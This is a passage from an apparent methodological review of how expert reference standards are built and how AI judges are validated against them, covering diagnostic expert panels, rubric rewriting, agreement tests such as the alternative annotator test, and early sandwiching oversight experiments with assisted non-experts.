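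Discussion also changed the definitions. Looking for signs of swelling in the centre of the retina, some specialists counted fatty deposits within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), while others counted them within two. They settled on one disc diameter for these photographs, although the limit was two for an earlier set used to tune the model. Experts can apply either rule consistently, so agreeing on a rule doesn't mean anyone saw the eye more accurately.

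The specialists in this study discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, and adjudication of this kind can't correct a mistake everyone makes. Individually, they found 74% to 82% of the moderate or worse cases. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 1% of these cases, and more if some lesions are hard for anyone to see.

The choice of reference also affected how much a model seemed to improve. Each score below is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen photograph with moderate or worse disease above a randomly chosen photograph without it.

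| Reference standard | Original model | Same model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Sharper images accounted for most of the gain measured against the majority vote, but the other changes, including more training data and a newer design, accounted for more than half of the gain measured against the consensus.

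The original model scored lower against the consensus than against the majority vote, although under the classical model a more reliable reference should raise a judge's score. Shared errors could explain this. A microaneurysm could fill one pixel or less in the original model's images, so the model probably missed some of the same small lesions that the specialists missed when working alone. The majority vote would have counted those misses as correct. But the differences are small, and only 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease.

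### Expert panels in diagnostic research

Medical researchers have long used panels to test diagnostic methods for conditions that have no error-free test, such as dementia and heart failure. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies and found little evidence about which procedures work best. More than a decade later, *Evaluating the performance of a video expert panel in assessing respiratory rate* still notes a lack of established guidance.

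One precaution is to hide the result of the test under evaluation from the panel. Otherwise the panel may give that result too much weight and make the test look more accurate than it is, which is called incorporation bias. Of the 53 studies that reported whether they hid any results, 21 showed the panel everything. Hiding a result can also cause mistakes, because the panel may need the information in it. Two studies therefore used staged unblinding, in which the panel decides once without the result and again after seeing it.

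Incorporation bias can also arise before a panel meets. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* tested how accurately doctors diagnose the cause of fainting. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the treating doctor and a research doctor agreed on it and the one-year follow-up led to the same diagnosis. They sent only the remaining cases to the panel. The treating doctor's diagnosis therefore helped to define the right answer, and an early mistake that influenced the later diagnoses would count as correct.

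Another precaution is to record each expert's verdict before the group meets. Only 24 of the 81 studies clearly had members assess cases individually first, while 46 didn't report what they did. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014) describes a panel of three experts who first answered questions online about 11 patients with suspected brain disease, and could not change those answers later. They then discussed their differences with a facilitator who made sure that everyone could speak.

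Agreement rose from 52% to 94% after the experts met, but their average confidence stayed at 85%. Some of the agreement also depended on a scoring rule. If an expert named both Alzheimer's and vascular disease as the cause, the researchers counted the answer as either one to make consensus easier. The experts also had to discuss how much deterioration counted as decline.

A dominant member is harder to detect. One of the three experts thought that members didn't participate equally in the discussion, although none felt unable to speak freely. In the study by Krause and colleagues, one specialist's first grades had a kappa of 0.91 with the consensus, as high as the majority vote's, while the other two had 0.80 and 0.82. We can't tell from the final grades whether that specialist saw more than the others or was more persuasive.

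Giving some cases to a second panel shows whether the result depends on who is on the panel. This matters because discussion within NeurIPS committees barely increased agreement between committees. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, gave the same 20 patients to both of its three-person panels. That is a small sample. If two panels agreed on 16 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would be about 56% to 94%.

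Later outcomes can give experts evidence they didn't have at the start. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on apps that suggest diagnoses, recommends that panels review what happened to patients after a set period. But experts still have to interpret outcomes. In the pilot by Handels and colleagues, the experts' first answers were unanimous 70% of the time when they had only the initial examination, and 52% when they also had two years of follow-up. Their confidence rose from 76% to 85%.

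For AI work, an outcome might be whether a code change caused a failure or whether a revenue forecast matched sales. Such outcomes usually exist only for work that somebody used, and a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong. It will be decades before anyone can check a forecast of Japan's elderly consumer market in 2050.

### Rewriting the criteria that AI judges dispute

If people disagree because a rubric is vague, a clearer rubric should reduce the disagreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this on five AI judges. They divided each rubric into clauses and measured how often the judges disagreed on each clause. An editor model then rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of the total, using the judges' reasons and the examples that had divided them, but no human scores. As a control, the editor rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same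 way.

Han and Kim registered their hypotheses in their own version-control system before the evaluation. The table compares the rewritten rubrics with the originals and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Change in agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
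| HealthBench (medical responses) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR (chat replies) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The measure of human agreement differs between benchmarks, so only the direction of those changes is comparable. Only the gain in alpha on SummEval met the criteria Han and Kim set in advance. The drop in human agreement on HealthBench was not significant after they corrected for testing nine hypotheses. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

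On SummEval, rewriting the other clauses left alpha almost unchanged, so it mattered which clauses the editor chose. But the editor had no human scores to show what the experts meant by a vague clause. For example, it might define "important information" in a summary as names, dates and figures. The judges would then agree more with each other, but their scores would move away from those of an expert who took the phrase to mean the main event.

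The experiment doesn't show that the extra agreement was worthless. Han and Kim compared the experts' scores with the average of all five judges, which was already fairly reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the rise in alpha from 0.577 to 0.646 increases the average's reliability only from about 0.87 to 0.90. Even if all of the extra agreement reflected real quality, the correlation with experts would rise by less than 2%, from 0.501 to about 0.51. The interval for the measured change is too wide to rule out a rise that small. Han and Kim also say that they did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent.

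Agreement with human raters was slightly higher on all three benchmarks when the editor rewrote the other clauses. This hints that the edits didn't help, but each difference could be due to chance.

Clearer wording could still fix plain mistakes. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response broke this rule, then marked the response as passing. The criterion's meaning was clear, so a rewrite that prevented this mistake would improve accuracy as well as agreement. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find clauses with several reasonable readings, and using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

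### Settling the standard before calibrating the judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with experts. The procedure comes from Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges for subjects such as news and politics.

1. Senior experts assess AI answers in interviews and explain their reasoning.
2. A small team turns recurring reasons into written rules, and revises them until other experts can apply them consistently.
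3. A largely separate group of experts uses the rules to label answers independently. A senior expert settles ordinary disagreements, while a larger group considers those that reflect deeper differences and takes a majority vote if it can't agree.
4. The team fixes the rules and adjusts the AI judge to match the experts' labels.

The order matters because only the judge can change in the last step. If the team could still revise the rules, it could raise the judge's score by redefining quality as whatever the judge already measured well.

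Two experts who had not helped write the rules for classifying sources reached an alpha of 0.82 on the answers used for calibration and 0.83 on a separate test set. The 0.83 also appears in NewsBench, but this isn't independent confirmation because some of the same researchers worked on it. On whether a source was state-controlled, alpha fell from 0.93 on the calibration answers to 0.69 on the test set, although the test interval is wide because few sources were state-controlled.

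Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI agents to devise their own ways of rating sources, without the experts' rules or labels. On finding bad sources, the agents had kappas of 0.03 and 0.30 with the experts, compared with 0.79 for the calibrated judge. But the experts' rules defined what counted as bad. Those rules treat the Russian broadcaster RT as state-controlled but not the BBC, and an agent without them might draw the line differently. The comparison shows that a judge needs to know the standard, not that the standard is right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set a different one.

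### A reference that the AI judge has influenced

An AI judge can affect the reference standard it is tested against if the adjudicator reads the judge's comments. In a test of EduPanel, an AI judge of teaching videos, 12 experts scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities without seeing the judge's scores (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026, *EduPanel*). One researcher set the final scores after reviewing the experts' ratings, their discussion and the judge's comments.

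Dong and colleagues therefore also compared the judge with the experts' blind ratings, averaged after removing the highest and lowest. They tested a second version of the judge, which used a GPT model instead of Gemini.

| Version | Average error against adjudicated scores | Average error against blind ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (the version used in the study) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT | 1.00 | 0.87 |

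The two versions were almost equally close to the blind ratings, but against the adjudicated scores the Gemini version seemed nearly twice as accurate.

In an invented example of this bias, two AI judges each give the right verdict on 80 of 100 reports, and their errors are independent. An adjudicator who would otherwise always be right reads the first judge's comments and accepts 10 of its 20 mistakes. The first judge now matches the reference on 90 reports. The second matches it on only about 74, because it gave the right verdict on most of the 10 reports where the reference is wrong. The first judge therefore appears much better, although the two are equally accurate.

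The EduPanel results follow this pattern, but contamination may explain only part of the gap. Averages of many people's scores bunch towards the middle of the scale, which penalises a judge that uses the whole scale, as the Gemini version did. The adjudicator also disagreed with the judge on 47% of the scores, so the adjudicated scores were not simply copied from the judge's.

Some of the judge's comments also justified changing the result. The judge found that one video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they didn't know enough to judge it. Adjudicating only disputed scores would have left this error in the reference, just as it would miss a lesion that all three retina specialists overlooked.

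Staged unblinding would let adjudicators use such comments without hiding their influence. The adjudicator would record a score before reading the comments, then record any change afterward with evidence, such as a textbook passage. Researchers could report the accuracy of the judge under test against both sets of scores. Ideally, the comments would come from several unlabeled sources, so the adjudicator couldn't tell which came from that judge.

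Contamination can also exaggerate the benefit of giving experts AI help. After the 12 experts saw the judge's comments, their average error fell by 0.14 points when measured against the adjudicated scores, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against four references based on the blind ratings.

### Agreement on a narrower question

Critics can object that all these procedures create artificial agreement by substituting an easier question. Two market analysts who may never agree on which report is better will almost always agree on whether a report contains a forecast. Screening raters against an answer key, as Fan and colleagues did, can have a similar effect.

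The classical model shows when narrowing the question makes a reference worse. Suppose one expert's overall score has a reliability of 0.4. It will then correlate with the average overall opinion of experts at √0.4, or 0.63. A narrow criterion might have a reliability of 0.9, but if its true score correlates with that overall opinion at only 0.5, the measured score will correlate with it at

0.5 × √0.9 = 0.47

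The narrow criterion gives much higher agreement but predicts experts' opinion of the whole report less well than the single overall score does. It would be the better predictor only if its true score correlated with overall opinion at more than about 0.67.

Other people can at least apply, criticise or replace a stated standard, which is hard to do with an unexplained overall score. The classification of sources supports this, since experts who had not written the rules applied them with high agreement. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how often a model cites commercial websites.

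The reply doesn't justify calling the result a measure of overall quality. To support that claim, researchers could ask experts who have never seen the rubric to compare the overall quality of some of the same reports, then check how well the rubric scores predict their choices. They could also have a second panel write its own rubric. If the two rubrics rank AI systems differently, the ranking depends partly on who wrote the rubric.

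### What an adjudicated label should record

A final label omits most of the information needed to judge its reliability. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists what medical researchers should report, including whether experts first judged cases independently, whether they saw the result of the test under evaluation, and how they settled disagreements, including any imbalance of power. Thirty recent studies omitted an average of 33% of the guideline's 20 items altogether, and most reported nothing about agreement between raters or panels.

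For AI work, each adjudicated label should come with the experts' first votes, their reasons, any dissent that remained after discussion, and a record of what the adjudicator had seen, especially any comments from the AI judge being tested. The first votes let others recalculate agreement or report results separately for disputed items. The reasons help show whether an expert changed a verdict because of a fact or gave way in a disagreement about priorities.

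For example, a senior examiner might rule that the first disputed answer on the Thai bar exam deserved a 7. The record would still include Examiner A's score of 1 and the reason for it, so a developer wouldn't automatically count a score of 1 from an AI judge as a mistake.

Some cases should stay unresolved. In the pilot by Handels and colleagues, the three experts still disagreed about the cause of one patient's symptoms after discussion. Two saw no degenerative brain disease and the third saw a vascular cause. The researchers reported the disagreement instead of forcing a diagnosis.

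## Comparisons of AI judges with expert-to-expert agreement

Experts are usually too expensive to judge every output, so researchers collect a limited number of expert verdicts and use them to decide whether an AI judge can do the rest. They usually test whether the judge agrees with experts at least as often as experts agree with one another. If it does, researchers often call it human-level.

Zheng and colleagues popularized the comparison of AI judges with expert-to-expert agreement in 2023 with MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers. GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures exclude ties, and the researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed after the two answers swapped places, so the 85% leaves out pairs that GPT-4 judged inconsistently. Experts agree much less when ties count as a third verdict. *The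 Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports 66% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 for three MT-Bench experts on 120 items.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (70.8%).

For HealthBench, OpenAI measured how well AI graders matched physicians' verdicts using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for criteria that a response met and for criteria it didn't. This prevents a grader from scoring well by marking every criterion as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and OpenAI says it did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

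GPT-4.1, which scored 0.709, seems to be about as good a judge as one physician and well short of perfect. The physicians passed 77% of responses, and pairs of them disagreed about 22% of the time. At those rates, one physician would score about 0.69 against another, pooled over all criteria. A perfect judge would score about 0.81 if the physicians' errors were independent and 77% of responses really deserved to pass. OpenAI may have averaged the 0.709 differently.

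### How low expert agreement hides a weak judge

Suppose one document in each pair is really better. Each expert picks it with probability p, the AI judge picks it with probability q, and all errors are independent. Then

judge–expert agreement − expert–expert agreement = (2p − 1) × (q − p)

The difference in accuracy, q − p, shrinks when multiplied by 2p − 1, and it shrinks most when experts are least accurate. The table shows this effect for a judge that is 10 percentage points less accurate than an expert.

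| Agreement between two experts | Accuracy of one expert | How far the judge falls short on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 8.9 points |
| 71% | 82% | 6.5 points |
| 58% | 70% | 4.0 points |
| 52% | 60% | 2.0 points |

An agreement rate measured on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a study of that size would usually detect none of these gaps. If experts choose at random, 2p − 1 is zero, and a judge that also chooses at random passes the test.

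For GDPval, ignoring ties, the grader's 5-point shortfall in agreement corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy, or 74% compared with an expert's 82%.

### Equal agreement with different errors

An AI judge can be as accurate as an expert and still be a poor replacement for one. Suppose system B's report is better than system A's in 60 of 100 comparisons. Experts pick the better report 82% of the time and make mistakes at random, so an expert will prefer B about 56 times. An AI judge is also right 82% of the time, but in all 18 of its mistakes it picks a report by A that contains convincing invented statistics, so it prefers B only 42 times.

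The AI judge agrees with an expert on about 71% of pairs, as often as two experts agree with each other, but it ranks the wrong system, A, first. More comparisons won't correct the ranking, because the judge's mistakes all favour A.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares the correlations between two AI judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person. Five AI judges and three people, who were not necessarily experts, scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages.

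The last column of the table divides the judge–person correlation by the square root of the product of the other two columns. This estimates how closely the average opinion of many such judges would match the average opinion of many such people. The result would be 1 if judges and people assessed the same quality and differed only through random errors.

| Criterion | Two AI judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Average opinions, estimated |
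|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On the first two criteria, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. The gap was smaller for task quality, which Mukherjee and colleagues consider the only objective criterion because raters could check whether an answer met the task's constraints.

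Averaging several judges could hide this problem. On hallucinations, a very large panel of judges like these would correlate with one person at about 0.40, above the 0.364 between two people. The panel would therefore pass the usual test, even though it would correlate with average human opinion at only 0.67. Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem. On a separate set of health answers, three judges fine-tuned on human labels used about as much of the scale as people did, but their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

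Mukherjee and colleagues report their results as angles between sets of scores, which they argue reveal what agreement figures can't. But they acknowledge that for a single criterion, the angle is just the correlation in different units. Neither measure shows who is right when AI judges and people differ. This matters most for hallucinations, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, although a rater can often check whether a claim is invented. Some of the gap could come from errors that the judges caught and the people missed.

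The study also shows how comparing a judge with an averaged reference can make the judge look better than it is. On task quality, the judges' correlation with individual people was 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people. Their correlation with the average of all three people was 0.519, exactly what the classical model predicts given that an average is less noisy. A researcher who compared 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly conclude that the judges did better than people. When Mukherjee and colleagues scored the judges and a left-out person against the same two people, the person's correlation was higher, at about 0.55 compared with 0.49 for the judges.

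### AI reviewers of research papers

Experts also disagree when they judge AI and human reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed comments from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two experts independently judged each of 908 comments on 27 papers, although not every comment received an answer to all three questions.

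| Question about the comment | Human reviewers' comments | AI reviewers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 84.7% (kappa 0.12) | 87.6% (kappa 0.47) |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 60.2% (0.34) | 59.3% (0.22) |
| Does it give enough evidence? | 83.9% (0.06) | 94.3% (0.29) |

Experts agree on correctness at nearly the same rate for AI and human reviewers' comments, but the kappas suggest that they are much better at agreeing on which AI comments are wrong. If both experts rejected comments equally often, these figures imply that when one expert called a comment wrong, the other did too about 54% of the time for AI comments, but only about 20% of the time for human ones. One expert's judgment of which human comments are wrong is therefore a particularly poor reference, and comparisons of AI and human error rates should use several experts per comment.

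AI reviewers also write more similar reviews than human reviewers do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR. The average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.882 for AI reviewers and 0.811 for people. This measures similarity of text, not agreement on which papers to accept, and some of the similarity comes from stock phrases. For example, "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. A second AI review that raises the same objection as the first is therefore weak evidence that the objection is sound.

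In a simpler task, AI models agreed with researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other. For *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers and two AI models rated the relevance of 280 papers. The researchers' kappa with each other was 0.310, while their kappas with the models ranged from −0.008 to 0.172. The models also used less of the scale, so part of the gap may come from how they assigned scores rather than which papers they judged relevant.

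### One label for an ambiguous item

A reference standard can also favour the wrong judge if experts have to choose one answer when several are reasonable. Suppose experts decide whether each of 100 reports is acceptable. Sixty are clear cases and 40 are borderline. Experts who have to choose usually call the borderline reports acceptable.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear reports | 60 | 40 |
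| Verdict on the 40 borderline reports | No | Yes |
| Matches the experts' majority label | 60% | 80% |
| Gives a reasonable verdict | 100% | 80% |

Judge 2 gets the higher score, although it made 20 clear mistakes and Judge 1 made none.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this kind of mismatch can lead researchers to select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best alternative. They tested five commercial models on public comments that people had rated for toxicity, and measured how often each model would agree with people on whether to allow a comment.

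Each rater had given only one rating, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If that share was 20% or less, the usual method, choosing the judge that most often matches the majority label, selected the best one. At 30%, it selected a judge that matched people's decisions 55% of the time, when another would have matched them 84% of the time. At 40%, the figures were 42% and 100%.

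The 34% therefore depends on an assumption about the raters, and the study doesn't show that the loss would be as large for experts who judge research reports. Either way, Guerdan and colleagues suggest a remedy that takes fairly little effort, which is to add a "maybe" option for cases where both yes and no are reasonable, or to let raters select every reasonable answer. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

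### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a stricter test that compares an AI judge with each expert separately.

1. At least three experts judge a shared set of items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researcher leaves out one expert and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. They can also tie.
3. The researcher calculates two shares: how often the judge did at least as well as the expert, and how often the expert did at least as well as the judge.
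4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the expert's share minus a margin. The margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because an AI judge saves more money when it replaces an expert.
5. The researcher repeats this for every expert and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

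This design removes the advantage of an averaged reference, because the judge and the left-out expert are compared with the same people. The result still depends heavily on the margin. Suppose the judge is closer on 20 of 100 items, the expert is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the shares are 75% for the judge and 80% for the expert. With a margin of 0.2, the judge only has to beat 60%, which it does with a p-value of about 0.01. If the results are the same for the other experts, the judge passes even though each expert is closer slightly more often than the judge is.

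Calderon and colleagues tested six models as judges on MT-Bench with plain instructions and couldn't show that any of them was an adequate replacement for even one of the three experts. GPT-4o, the best of them, matched the majority verdict 68% of the time. GPT-4 had apparently reached human level on the same benchmark two years earlier. But each expert had judged only about 82 of the items, and most items had just two experts, so the test could easily have missed a judge that was good enough. Failing the test doesn't show that a judge was worse than an expert.

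No model passed on SummEval with plain instructions either, although two did when the prompt included four scored examples. SummEval may be an unfairly hard test. The experts' scores correlated at 0.74, which suggests they were given after the experts had reviewed their largest disagreements and seen one another's ratings. The AI judges had to match those scores without that help.

Low expert agreement can make this test either easier or harder to pass. If three experts and a judge all answer yes-or-no questions by coin toss, the judge and a left-out expert will tie on 75% of items, and each will be closer to the other two experts on 12.5%. With a margin of 0.2 and 100 items, the judge will therefore almost always pass. But inconsistent experts also make the results more variable, so a fairly good judge may fail on a small sample. Calderon and colleagues warn about both problems and advise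 using more items and a margin below 0.1 when agreement is low.

A judge scores highest by always predicting the majority vote, or the average if experts give numerical scores. A judge that consistently applied a reasonable minority view, like Examiner A's reading of the Thai bar exam rules, would score poorly.

### Swapping a rating and checking agreement

The alternative annotator test needs the same experts to judge most of the items, which is rare in large studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that works when different people judge different items. The new test draws three human ratings for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the AI judge's rating and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the items. The judge passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less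 than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples.

If alpha among people is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4 and can rise to 0.44 and still pass. If alpha is 0.2, disagreement can rise from 0.8 to 0.88, so the permitted drop in alpha is twice as large. Two of the three pairs of raters in the mixed group include the judge, so mixed alpha is about a third of the human alpha plus two-thirds of the judge's agreement with one person. This formula can be used to calculate the lowest judge–human agreement that can pass in a very large sample.

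| Alpha among people | Lowest judge–human agreement that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 |

At an alpha of about 0.13, the minimum falls to zero and a judge that guesses at random can pass. This fits the simulations by Omar and colleagues, in which random judges began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which is lenient because a judge that barely agrees with people could pass there. Many of the expert studies discussed earlier have values between 0.3 and 0.5, where the test is stricter but a judge noticeably worse than an expert can still pass.

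Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of the 201 combinations passed when the models reasoned step by step. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. One set of images had known answers, so the researchers could check whether the models that passed were also accurate. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

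That is encouraging, but people were right about 94% of the time on those images, while experts who judge business documents or research reports agree with each other far less. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that their test can't detect mistakes that a judge shares with people.

An AI judge can pass overall and still be a poor substitute for some groups of raters. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

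### Adding a model to a group of experts

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a variation in which the model joins the experts instead of replacing one. Three experts from a group of seven answered questions, such as how strong the evidence was, about each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. The researchers measured how closely the experts' answers matched, then added a model's answers and measured again.

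Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano did not significantly change overall agreement, but adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the papers more generously than the experts did. As in the study of Indian languages, the models' answers were also more similar to one another than to the experts'.

The researchers conclude that the two GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts, which is too strong. In a group of three experts and one model, half of the six pairs include only experts, so the group's average shows only half of any gap in agreement. If experts agree with each other 80% of the time and the model agrees with them 60% of the time, the average falls only to 70%. The researchers also relied on finding no significant difference across 24 papers. To show equivalence, they would have needed to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and then rule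 out anything larger.

The third reason is the choice of measure. Alpha among the experts was only 0.34 on multiple-choice questions, so the researchers switched to the share of matching answers, which doesn't correct for chance agreement. They point out that at least two of the three experts agreed on 92% of these questions, but at least two will always agree when there are two options, and will agree by chance 62% of the time when there are four equally popular options. For the long written answers, GPT-5 itself judged how much the answers overlapped.

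### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used a two-step test to evaluate 54 AI judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three trained professionals had compared each answer with a reference answer, and the judges did the same. Agreement between pairs of professionals averaged a kappa of 0.801, though this is a narrower task than judging a report.

1. The judge's scores must correlate with the three people's average at 0.80 or more. Thirty-six judges passed.
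2. The researchers calculate the judge's average kappa with the three people, subtract the average kappa between people, and divide by the standard deviation of the human kappas. A result between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and a result above 1 as "super-consistent". Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent.

A judge can pass the first step while being clearly less accurate than a person. If we treat 0.801 as the reliability of a single rater, a fourth person's ratings would correlate at about 0.86 with the average of the other three, and only about ten judges did that well.

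In the second step, the standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of people. If the three pairs agreed almost equally well, even a tiny difference from the human average would make a judge fail. The published scores also don't follow from the published formula. Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of 0.798, slightly below the human average, so its score should be negative, but Han and colleagues report 0.61. They say the human average changes with the model in the group, but their formula doesn't include this. The count of 27 successful judges is hard to interpret until they explain the calculation.

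Han and colleagues say that super-consistent judges might be more reliable than people or might be oversimplifying. Their results don't show which, but under test theory a good judge should agree with people more than people agree with one another. If errors are independent, a perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.9 with each person. The best judge had 0.813, so any real lead it has over people is small.

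### Claims that each test supports

None of these tests can distinguish a judge that is right from one that makes the same mistakes as the experts, so passing them is evidence only that the judge agrees with experts of the same kind.

| Test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| The judge agrees with one expert as often as two experts agree | The judge is about as accurate as one expert, if errors are independent and the sample is large |
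| Alternative annotator test | The judge can replace one expert, with a loss no larger than the margin |
| Swapping one rating in three | The judge can supply one rating per item without raising disagreement by more than 10% |
| Adding the model to the group | The study found no large drop in agreement |
| The two-step test by Han and colleagues | The judge agrees with people at a similar rate when all of them have a reference answer |

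At best, these results show that a judge is interchangeable with one expert, and replacing a whole panel requires closer agreement with the reference. Suppose single-rater reliability is 0.5 and the reference is the average of three experts. Another expert would correlate with the reference at 0.61, a second panel of three at 0.75, and a perfect judge at 0.87. A judge that correlates at 0.65 could reasonably replace one expert, but it would need to reach about 0.75 to replace the panel. Above that level, the original panel can't be the only reference for the judge, because many of the remaining disagreements may be the panel's mistakes.

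To claim that a judge is better than an expert, researchers would first have to run the alternative annotator test without a margin. The judge might still win only because it predicts popular opinion well, so they would also need evidence from outside the original votes, such as facts or later outcomes. For example, other specialists could check a random sample of cases where the judge and the panel disagree, comparing both verdicts with sources without knowing which came from the judge. The fact-checkers who reviewed NewsBench did part of this, but only for claims that the AI judge had rejected and experts had accepted. A full comparison would also need the claims that the judge accepted and the experts rejected.

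## Oversight experiments: what assisted non-experts can be shown to achieve

Expert disagreement limits tests of people as well as tests of AI judges. In oversight experiments such as sandwiching, non-experts use AI help to judge work. If the experts who set the reference standard often disagree, the results can understate the benefit of that help or make harmful help look useful. An early experiment avoided both problems by using questions with answer keys.

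### Exam questions with an answer key

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of questions from school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which tests how well people understand a story of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. They could ask an AI assistant anything, but the assistant was far weaker than current models and often wrong.

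| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, direct answers | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

The human scores are averages of four participants, who each answered 100 questions with help and 100 without. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each group for scoring too high without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Including the fifth participant would have raised the unaided MMLU score to about 63%.

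Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the assistant. That feedback is impossible for work without an answer key. Even with the feedback, participants were overconfident. When the four participants' combined vote on an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

A person and a model can beat either one alone even if the person has no skill at checking the model's work. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the MMLU questions and guess among four options on the rest, which gives them 57% overall. If they accept the model's direct answer whenever they would have guessed, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions, they will score

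0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

That is what the assisted participants scored. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, propose the same explanation after reanalysing the data. They found that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. People may simply have asked more about the questions they found hardest, so this doesn't show that long conversations cause mistakes. But the finding gives little support to the idea that participants succeeded by cross-examining the model. If they mostly supplied knowledge that the model lacked, the benefit will disappear once they have no such knowledge left to add.

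### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which people could contribute less knowledge of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited online chose between two answers to questions that required specialist knowledge. GPT-4 was right on 75% of these questions, and participants knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They discussed each question with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

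Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%, so a useful method has to beat both that score and the score of unaided people. The study found no overall advantage for either method, although reading both arguments improved accuracy on the quarter of questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A 4-point loss on the other questions would cancel a 12-point gain on these.

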